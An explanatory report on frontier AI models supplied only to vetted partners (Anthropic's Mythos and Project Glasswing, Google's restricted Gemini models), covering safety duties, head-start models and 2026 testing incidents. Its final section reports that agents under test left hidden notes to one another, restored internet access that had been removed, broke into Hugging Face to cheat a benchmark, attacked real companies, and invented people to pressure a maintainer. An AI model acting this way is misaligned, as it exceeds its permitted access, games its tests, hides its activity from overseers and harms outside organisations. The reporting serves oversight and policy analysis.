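# Safety obligations when frontier AI models are deployed only to private partners

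## What does it mean to deploy a model only to partners?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Until recently, they usually tested a new model for weeks or months and then offered it to anyone who wanted it. Since April 2026, several of these developers have supplied their most capable models only to companies and agencies they choose. The leading example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers also use such models internally. Many safety duties, in law and in the companies' own policies, begin when a developer releases a model to the public, so it matters which duties still apply to a developer that does not release its model publicly.

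"Frontier" is a loose word, and lawmakers have mostly replaced it with a threshold for the computation used in training. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to be among the most capable, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure. These thresholds are attractive because developers can work out in advance whether a model will exceed them, though they don't measure what the model can do.

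A model is also different from a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content filters. The difference matters because a developer can run one model behind two sets of filters and sell the two resulting systems to different people.

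### Three ways to use a model

Bengio and colleagues divide deployment into internal use by the developer and external use, which they split into use by private customers and use by the public. That gives three modes of deployment. Public release makes a model available to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads it. Partner-only deployment supplies it to selected outside organisations. In internal deployment, only the company that developed the model uses it.

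An older scheme, from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), has six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through a programming interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. These levels mostly describe how much of the model the developer releases, whereas partner-only deployment describes who receives it. The two are separate, since a developer could in principle give one trusted partner the full weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) while giving the public no access.

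Researchers disagree about what counts as "internal deployment". Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve the term for systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that restriction and count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use it. They suggest calling models that nobody outside the developer can use "unreleased models".

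Charnock and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least for safety duties. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. Under the exclusive definition, that internal deployment would have ended when the first partner started using the model, even though the risks of using it in-house had not changed. It is simpler to use the three modes to describe each use of a model. One model can then be in two or three modes at once, and a rule may cover one use but not another.

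Internal use can also be either a stage before release or permanent, as Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially inside the company before releasing that model. Other models may never be released. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers about models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on what companies would do with such models, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small, and some participants pointed to pressures to release the models, such as the need to earn money from them and a culture of boasting about them.

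### How the three modes differ in practice

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare external with internal deployment on how companies configure a system, who can access it, what it is used for and what outsiders can see. Their external column effectively describes public release, since it assumes anonymous users and journalists who can try the product. Deployment to partners fits neither column. The table adapts their comparison and adds a partner column, based mainly on the terms in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current model in the Mythos line, and on Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes the partner programme that began with Mythos Preview.

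| | Public release | Partner-only deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Anyone who signs up, pays or downloads; users are mostly anonymous | Organisations that the developer has chosen and vetted | Employees, sometimes only certain teams; other AI systems |
| **Safeguards** | Trained refusals, content filters, usage restrictions | Fewer blocks on approved work such as cyber defence; the developer keeps prompts and responses for safety monitoring | Often reduced; some versions comply with any request |
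| **Permissions** | For hosted models, a metered and logged interface with limited reach | Access on the developer's terms, but partners can point the model at their own code and infrastructure | Can include changing the system's standing instructions, running code on company servers and launching training runs |
| **Outside visibility** | User reports, independent research, press coverage, rivals' scrutiny | Partners see the model at work; others depend on what partners and the developer publish | What the developer discloses, by choice or because a law requires it |

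Partners are closer to employees than to the public in the safeguards they face. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2, the partner model, and Fable 5.2, the public one, as the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Mythos scores 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable scores 74.6%, so the safeguards make little difference to that sort of work. Partners' advantage is concentrated in cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do the most damage. Their permissions are closer to the public's. They can use the model on their own systems, but the published terms don't give them access to the developer's training runs.

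The partner and internal columns both rest on limited evidence. The partner column is based on one company's terms, and another developer could write stricter or looser ones. The internal column describes what internal use makes possible, but it is hard to say how common each item is. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that no public evidence showed what internal systems could reach inside a company, and they called their own account speculative. The evidence has improved since then. Companies now describe some of their internal uses, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, which Charnock and colleagues describe as the first of its kind.

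### Borderline cases

Outside evaluators are the most common case that is hard to classify. METR's staff are outsiders, but they use the model to look for faults, not to run a business of their own. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes have also tested non-public versions of developers' filters. Stix and colleagues count such testers among a company's internal users, and SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access primarily for developing or evaluating a model. Treating evaluation as part of development seems right, but much depends on how "primarily" is interpreted, because a partner can use and evaluate a model at the same time. For example, a bank does both if it receives an unreleased model, runs it over its own software and sends the developer a list of the model's mistakes.

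Stix and colleagues note that company-wide access may include contractors, depending on their contracts and confidentiality agreements. The useful test is whose work the contractor is doing. An engineer on contract who uses the model on the developer's own code is in the same position as an employee, while a consultancy that uses it to serve its own clients is a partner, even if the contract calls it something else.

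Cloud resellers put a third company between the developer and the user. The European Commission lists cloud services, along with APIs and downloads, as ways for a model to reach the EU market, so using a reseller does not exempt the developer from the Act. If the cloud company only hosts the model for customers the developer has approved, the deployment is still partner-only. If the reseller can admit customers itself, the developer has given up the choice of users that defines partner-only deployment, and the quality of the vetting depends on the reseller.

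Government users can be internal or external. Stix and colleagues list government partners among the possible internal users, alongside red-teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and artists in early-access programmes. The internal label suits an agency that tests a model but fits poorly when an agency runs the model in its own operations, since it would ordinarily count as an outside organisation. One agency may well do both. SB 53 complicates this further by excluding lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

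Some partner-only deployments are temporary previews, in which a developer starts with a few selected customers and widens access later. This approach is long-standing advice. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a 2024 paper on standards for general-purpose AI, recommends it because a developer can update or withdraw a hosted model with little disruption while few people depend on it. But a model called a preview may not be meant for wider release. Anthropic said at launch that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, according to a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Anthropic later gave the public comparable capabilities through the Fable models, with added safeguards. Whether "the model" has been public since then depends on whether one means the weights or the less restricted version that partners use.

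### Why safety duties attach to release

The meaning of deployment is partly inherited from product law. European product law applies its requirements when a product first reaches the market. The European Commission's *What does it mean 'placing a product on the Union market'?*, a guide to the rules on energy-efficient goods, explains that this happens only once for each individual product and that the date determines which requirements the product must meet. This rule works very well for a refrigerator, because the date is easy to establish, the design is finished, and the appliance is unlikely to have harmed anyone while it was still in the factory.

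According to Kwon and Casper, AI regulation took over the rule's assumptions that development and deployment happen at different times, that risk comes from external use, and that duties should therefore begin at market entry. Frontier models fit none of these assumptions well. A company may keep training a model that its staff already rely on, and may use it to build the next one. The treatment of in-house use has also never been entirely consistent. EU guidance has long held that goods made for the manufacturer's own use do not count as placed on the market, but the law firm Cooley (2022) noted that the 2022 edition added an example that seems to conflict with this, in which a manufacturer supplies its own employees.

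Irreversibility is a better reason, at least for some models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a 2026 paper on pre-release risk management, stresses that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back or monitor how people use them. The developer must therefore do any checks before publishing. This argument is much weaker for hosted models, which the developer can change or switch off, and the partner-only models known so far are hosted.

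Release also brings scrutiny that regulators don't have to fund. Users complain, researchers run their own tests, journalists write about failures and competitors look for weaknesses. Companies often make real improvements in response. Stix and colleagues argue that reputation and the wish for a useful product also push developers to invest in safety before a wide release, and that both incentives are weaker for systems that only staff will see. Kwon and Casper are largely right that internal deployment generates no such outside signals. METR has had access and there are occasional leaks, but outsiders learn most of what they know about internal use when the company decides to tell them.

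Partner-only deployment keeps only some of this scrutiny. Partners are often expert users, and they can complain to the developer or stop paying. But independent researchers did not get access to Mythos Preview and had to work with public models, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the partner programme. The developer also chose which organisations got access, and a partner that values its access has some reason to keep criticism private.

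Other industries show that lawmakers can impose safety duties before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and to medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. In both, oversight starts while the risks are least understood. The comparison shows that earlier duties are possible, but not that they would be easy to design, because nuclear and drug regulators have decades of practice and a fairly settled idea of what to measure, which AI regulators do not yet have.

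### The main rules and four duties

Four sets of rules come up most often. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that amendments brought the act into line with California's law. Safety frameworks are developers' published policies on how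 they assess severe risks and what they will do at each level of risk.

Four duties largely determine how much protection remains when a model has no public users. Monitoring means watching how people use the model and how it behaves, for instance by keeping prompts and responses long enough to check them. Usage restrictions limit who may use the model and for what, through filters, trained refusals or contracts. Incident reporting means telling an authority about serious incidents, and California's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Liability is the obligation to pay for harm, including harm to people who may have no connection to the developer or the partner.

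## Which models have gone only to partners, and why?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic has restricted every Mythos model since. Google has done the same with several Gemini models, though it opened the two most capable ones to the public after about two weeks. Both companies say these models could help attackers and that defenders should have them first.

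### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the programme's launch page, lists twelve launch partners. They are Anthropic itself, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation and nine technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which would average at most about $2 million for each of the first fifty or so organisations. It also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

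Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at finding flaws to its skill at programming, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find what is wrong with it. Restricting it for security reasons therefore left everyone outside the programme without Anthropic's best coding model, including people with no interest in cybersecurity.

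On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It wrote that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the additions, so outsiders can't check how well they fit that description.

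At launch, Anthropic said it was limiting access to partners to give defenders a head start. In June it added that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that could reliably prevent cyber misuse, and that it was hard to make safeguards precise enough to avoid blocking legitimate work. These reasons imply different end dates. The first stops applying once defenders have fixed the flaws they can find, and the second once somebody builds adequate safeguards, even if those flaws are still unfixed.

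### Fable for the public, Mythos for partners

Before the end of June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards in place, alongside a restricted Mythos 5, and the US government had briefly forced it to suspend both under an export-control order. The two share the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using the abilities that Anthropic held back in April.

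The restriction has since spread from one model to a set of capabilities. By late 2026, security teams could apply to Anthropic for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos and on two models from its ordinary product lines, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Life scientists could apply for advanced biology capabilities. The safeguards on the ordinary models block substantial cyber ability. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on Anthropic's cyber-scenario test, higher than the partner-only Mythos 5.1 (61.7%) but lower than Mythos 5.2 (76.3%).

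Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's launch price. Mythos also now runs Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, which lets the company supply the model's findings without giving access to the model.

### Google's restrictions

Google began with smaller, specialised models. On July 21, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it would offer only to governments and trusted partners, through its code-repair tool CodeMender. Like Anthropic, Google cited a head start for defenders and the risk of misuse as its reasons. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no price, selection criteria or date for general release.

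Google then set up a permanent channel, the Fairwind Program. According to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, it serves a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page lists healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of high-priority defenders. The programme offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which is separate from the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash. Restricting a specialised variant deprives the public of much less than restricting a company's best general model.

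On September 30, Google restricted its best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts to avoid misuse by hackers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access and said it would gather testers' feedback before a wider release. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

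The restricted phase lasted 13 days. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu (2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, and Google opened the model to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*). Gemini 4 Carbon went through the same sequence a few weeks later (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, but did so at the US government's request.

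By December 2026, then, the lasting restrictions cover the Mythos models and Google's specialised cyber models.

| Model | Restricted from (2026) | First recipients | Price per million tokens, input / output | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | April 7 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | $25 / $125 | Newer Mythos models have followed, all for partners only |
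| **Claude Mythos 5.2** | Launch | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists | $8 / $40 | Partners only; the public gets Fable 5.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber** | July 21 | Governments and trusted partners | None published at launch | No public release announced |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | September 30 | Vetted cybersecurity experts | $2 / $10 (introductory) | Public since October 13 |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | Late October | Selected cyber defenders | $2 / $10, doubling on December 1 | Public since November 10 |

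### Why defenders might need a head start

An attacker who finds a flaw only has to write a working exploit, while a defender who finds it has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both get a better model on the same day, the attacker will tend to finish first.

Software security already handles this through responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and keeps quiet for a fixed period, usually 90 days, while the vendor fixes it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that AI is making this practice less effective. It works only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, and AI agents now let many people find the same flaw cheaply. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it fixes, and they now need hours, rather than days or weeks, to build an exploit from it. The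 remaining way to create a delay is to restrict access to the model itself.

The danger is worth taking seriously because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish, according to a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Landolt and colleagues cite.

The best-known evidence that defenders can make use of early access comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser after getting early access to Mythos Preview. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity and fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks.

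The jump from 22 to 271 is impressive, but it is not a clean comparison of two models. Mozilla ran Mythos Preview inside a system, built on its existing testing tools, that generated test cases, ran many searches in parallel, removed duplicates and checked patches. Some of the gain may have come from that system. The count also doesn't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented, because nobody knows which of the 271 flaws an attacker would have found and used. Mozilla also had the staff and tools to handle a large number of reports, which many software projects lack.

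### A game about release timing

Landolt and colleagues try to work out how long a head start should last. They use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and the other players respond. The leader is an AI lab, and the other players are a defender and an attacker. The lab can release the new model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender immediately and to the attacker after a private window.

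The defender and attacker then race over up to three vulnerabilities for 48 one-week rounds. The defender must detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker must detect the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each side attempts one step per round, and its AI model determines the chance of success. An attacker with a working exploit can strike every round. Each strike does damage in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the patch, and everyone has installed it about nine weeks after it ships.

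The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The lab's payoff is

*U* = *u* − *c* × *ℓ*

where *u* is the defender's welfare (expected damage counted as a negative number, less a small cost for each action), *c* is the cost of holding the model back for one round, and *ℓ* is the number of rounds before the attacker gets it.

Under the estimated success rates, who has Mythos Preview first affects whether a patch ships before an exploit is ready. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), while the defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch (1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1). If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, it needs nearly 12 weeks (1/0.22 + 1/0.14), so on average the defender ships first.

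With two vulnerabilities, the lab does best with a private window of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Attack frequency falls to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. The defender's welfare rises by 3.48, on a scale where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. Attack frequency in the game is also 0.27 when both sides have GPT-4o, a far weaker model, so the window roughly cancels the increase in attacks that better AI would otherwise bring.

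The 24-week figure depends heavily on calibration. With one vulnerability instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. Real partners are dealing with thousands of flaws, but the game is impractical to solve for more than a few. The result depends just as much on the penalty assigned to delay. Landolt and colleagues had no public data for this penalty, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. If the penalty is high enough, the best window is zero.

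The success rates are also estimates, supplied by five expert personas that another AI model, GPT-5.1, played after reading benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues tested how much this matters by drawing 150 sets of rates from the spread of the personas' answers. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, some private window was best in 95% of draws. The general conclusion is therefore fairly robust within the game, although five personas run on one model may share its mistakes and so disagree too little.

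The actual restrictions don't match the recommended window very well. A 168-day window starting on April 7 would have ended on September 22. Anthropic released Fable long before that, but with safeguards, which the game doesn't include as an option. If the safeguards hold, attackers get a model that is better at most things but not at attacking, and defenders can keep their advantage after the public release. Argon's 13 days cover less than two rounds of the game, far too short for most flaws to go from discovery to a shipped patch. Google's restriction makes more sense as a final trial with expert testers than as a head start.

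Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker gets the new capability only when the lab releases it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops this assumption. Attackers might steal the model, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's model. A private window protects a defender only if the defender puts protection in place before the attacker finds such a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

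*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *τ* is the length of the window. Commey's baseline has defenders taking about five months on average and attackers just over a year. At those rates, a 24-week window protects a typical chosen defender with a probability of 58%, and a 13-day window with a probability of 8%. The rates are illustrative assumptions, but the formula puts the emphasis in the right place: a window's length means little without knowing how fast its recipients act.

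### Defenders outside the circle

The game has a single defender who always gets early access, but most real defenders have to wait. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access only in September 2026, at least 21 weeks after Project Glasswing began. That wait was nearly as long as the window recommended on the basis of the game. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June it was supplying about 200.

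Commey shows that this kind of exclusion backfires if capable attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, because the attackers then have the capability for longer. A state agency, for example, can steal a model or train its own, which a small hospital generally can't do. Commey's baseline assumes that attackers are faster, with an average wait of 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders outside the programme.

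Defenders of the restriction can reply that outsiders benefit from partners' work. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, every Firefox user is safer, including those at ENISA. Anthropic chose partners whose code many others rely on, which makes the most of this effect. This is a good argument for widely used software, but it doesn't apply to a water company's custom control system or to a government that wants to check its own networks.

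A drawback of immediate release is that it would also reach the many low-skilled attackers who have no substitute. Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Early access for defenders followed by public release does best in 31.3% of them, permanent restriction in 18.3%, and some form of immediate release in the rest. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. The share for permanent restriction, for example, varies from 7.7% to 32.3%. Commey's public releases also involve downloadable weights, whereas Fable and Argon stay on the developers' servers, where the developers can keep monitoring them. The comparison is more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging Glasswing.

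### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Pesoli and colleagues explain why by calculating the cost of each accepted fix as the total cost of generating reports, checking them, preparing patches and having maintainers review them, divided by the number of reports that turn out to be genuine. AI sharply cuts the cost of generating reports, but the other steps still take people's time, and weak reports add checking without adding fixes. Pesoli and colleagues expect open-source projects to suffer most, because reports can arrive at machine speed while volunteers, funding and release schedules stay as they were.

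This is the most serious weakness in the head-start argument, because both formal models depend on how fast defenders repair flaws. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, how fast the defender writes and tests patches affects the outcome more than any other capability. In Commey's formula, a 24-week window has a 58% chance of protecting defenders if they take five months on average to deploy protection, but about a 30% chance if they take a year. Once the window closes, any attacker with the newly public model can look for flaws that remain unfixed.

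Patching is also risky, because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In the game with two vulnerabilities, attackers who do this account for up to 54% of exploits when users are slow to install patches.

Anthropic replies that the same model can help with repair. Many partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, and Anthropic said it was talking to third parties about reviewing and patching open-source software on a larger scale. This should help partners with large engineering teams, but it helps less where a human maintainer must approve every change. Most of the initial funding was for use of the model, with up to $100 million in credits compared with $4 million in donations to open-source security, although partners could also spend credits on writing patches.

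### Commercial advantage and rivals

The chosen firms also compete with firms that were not chosen. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to customers who care about security. Months of exclusive access to the best available tool for finding flaws could help all of them win business. Anthropic has partly addressed this by promising to share what it learns with the whole industry, and these companies do maintain software that billions of people depend on. The release of Fable narrowed the advantage further by making the model's general abilities available to everyone. But partners keep their lead in cybersecurity, which is the security companies' entire business.

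Public selection criteria and a full list of recipients would make it easier to tell whether a developer picked partners for their exposure to attack or for their commercial value. Google published no criteria for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and Anthropic gave a general criterion in June but no names. Pesoli and colleagues also argue that, in the longer term, defenders can't safely depend on a few providers for price, access and the ability to audit their tools. They recommend combining frontier models with open-weight models and conventional testing.

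Competition limits what partner-only release can achieve. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Google soon launched a competitor. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reported that the cyber version scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, ahead of a Claude Mythos model. One benchmark doesn't show that the two are equally able to attack a real network, but Mythos no longer seems unique.

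Defenders do not necessarily lose their head start when a rival developer catches up. Google also restricted its cyber models, so its progress gave attackers no easy access. Even if attackers found a substitute after nine months on average, the middle of Anthropic's forecast, Commey's formula would still give a 24-week window a 54% chance of protecting a typical partner, only slightly below the baseline. The situation would change more if someone released a comparable model without effective safeguards. Sophisticated attackers would then have the capability whatever Anthropic did, and keeping Mythos from most defenders would be justified only if it still prevented enough misuse by others to make up for the protection those defenders lost.

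## What can go wrong before a model is released to the public?

Restricting a model keeps most attackers from using it directly, but people with access can still misuse it, thieves can steal it, and the model itself can do harm. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. None of these tests involved partners using a model in their ordinary work.

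### Four routes to harm

The most obvious risk is that a partner's staff will misuse the model. A reputable company can still employ someone dishonest or careless, and vetting the company reveals little about each employee. Misuse is hard to spot in a programme for finding software flaws, because an employee who wants to sell a flaw makes much the same requests as a colleague who wants to fix it.

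Outsiders can also steal access. A thief with an employee's login can use the model until somebody notices and cancels the login, and each new partner adds logins to steal. Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief can train away the model's refusals and the developer has no more control over the weights than if it had published them. Weights can be stolen even if the developer has no partners.

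A model can also act outside its instructions without anyone intending harm. The danger is greatest with agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent with a hard task may try methods that its operator never considered, and if it can reach the internet, it may harm people with no connection to the operator.

Finally, errors can compound when a model helps build its successor. Developers use models to write training code, generate training data and check other models' work. A mistake in any of these tasks can affect the next model, which may then do the same tasks for the one after it. This risk comes almost entirely from internal use, since partners don't normally take part in training.

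### The 2026 testing incidents

All the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice target so that testers can measure its skill. Testers often switch off safeguards because a refusal would hide what the model can do. The table draws on first-hand accounts in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. For Google, it uses the company's statement as reported in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

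| | OpenAI models | Claude models | Gemini | AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | July 2026, with early signs from May | From April 2026, plus one case in January | May 2026 | July 25–28, 2026 |
| **Who ran the model** | OpenAI | Anthropic, in environments built by the testing company Irregular | Irregular, for Google | AISI |
| **Safeguards off or missing** | Product filters, automatic review of actions, monitoring of the models' reasoning | Misuse filters and monitoring; internet open by mistake | Internet open by mistake; no details of other safeguards | Developers' cyber filters off and internet on, both deliberately; no live monitoring |
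| **Harm found** | Control of Hugging Face servers; loss of credentials and some private data | Break-ins at outside organisations; user data copied and records deleted in one case | Access to three companies' protected systems; no damage, according to Google | No real-world harm found |
| **How it became known** | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16; OpenAI linked it to its own models on July 20 and said so the next day | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and published on July 30 | Irregular told Google in late July; Google confirmed it on September 18, after a press report | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 |

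OpenAI's incident began inside its own research systems, where its agents were supposed to work alone and offline. In May, during training, some of them found that they could use an internal service that supplies software packages to leave notes for one another and reach the internet. A team at OpenAI saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of those signs. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, and resumed testing. By July 8, the agents had restored both the notes and the internet access.

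The agents tried to cheat on the test by looking for answers on outside services and breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. Most agents already had the answer they needed, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Many continued because they had read a public version of the grading code, which was stricter than the one OpenAI was using.

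An internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had effective protections but applied them to customers' use and not to this test, so in this case at least, tying safeguards to release left outsiders exposed. In a later experiment, OpenAI's standard ChatGPT set-up made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

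In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for defenders to have broad access to AI. The breach supports his first point better than his second, because Hugging Face needed to know what OpenAI's agents were doing, and it could not have learned that from access to the model.

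Anthropic's three original incidents involved three models and three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the internet it was using was simulated. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

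Gemini entered one company's system by guessing passwords and two others with credentials that someone had left in public. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the model stopped after determining that the companies were real, and that Google did not consider the model's behavior misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had informed the three companies but did not think the incidents required public disclosure.

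AISI ran one challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but wrote that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding.

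### Faulty tests or faulty models?

Much of this looks like bad test management. Irregular has confirmed that the break-ins involving Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models, and separate OpenAI tests, were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four independent failures would have revealed more about the models. Willison was also unsurprised by the AISI results, because AISI had left internet access on and turned the filters off. Constantin is right that the Irregular cases shouldn't count as independent evidence, but the Hugging Face break-in and AISI's test had different causes.

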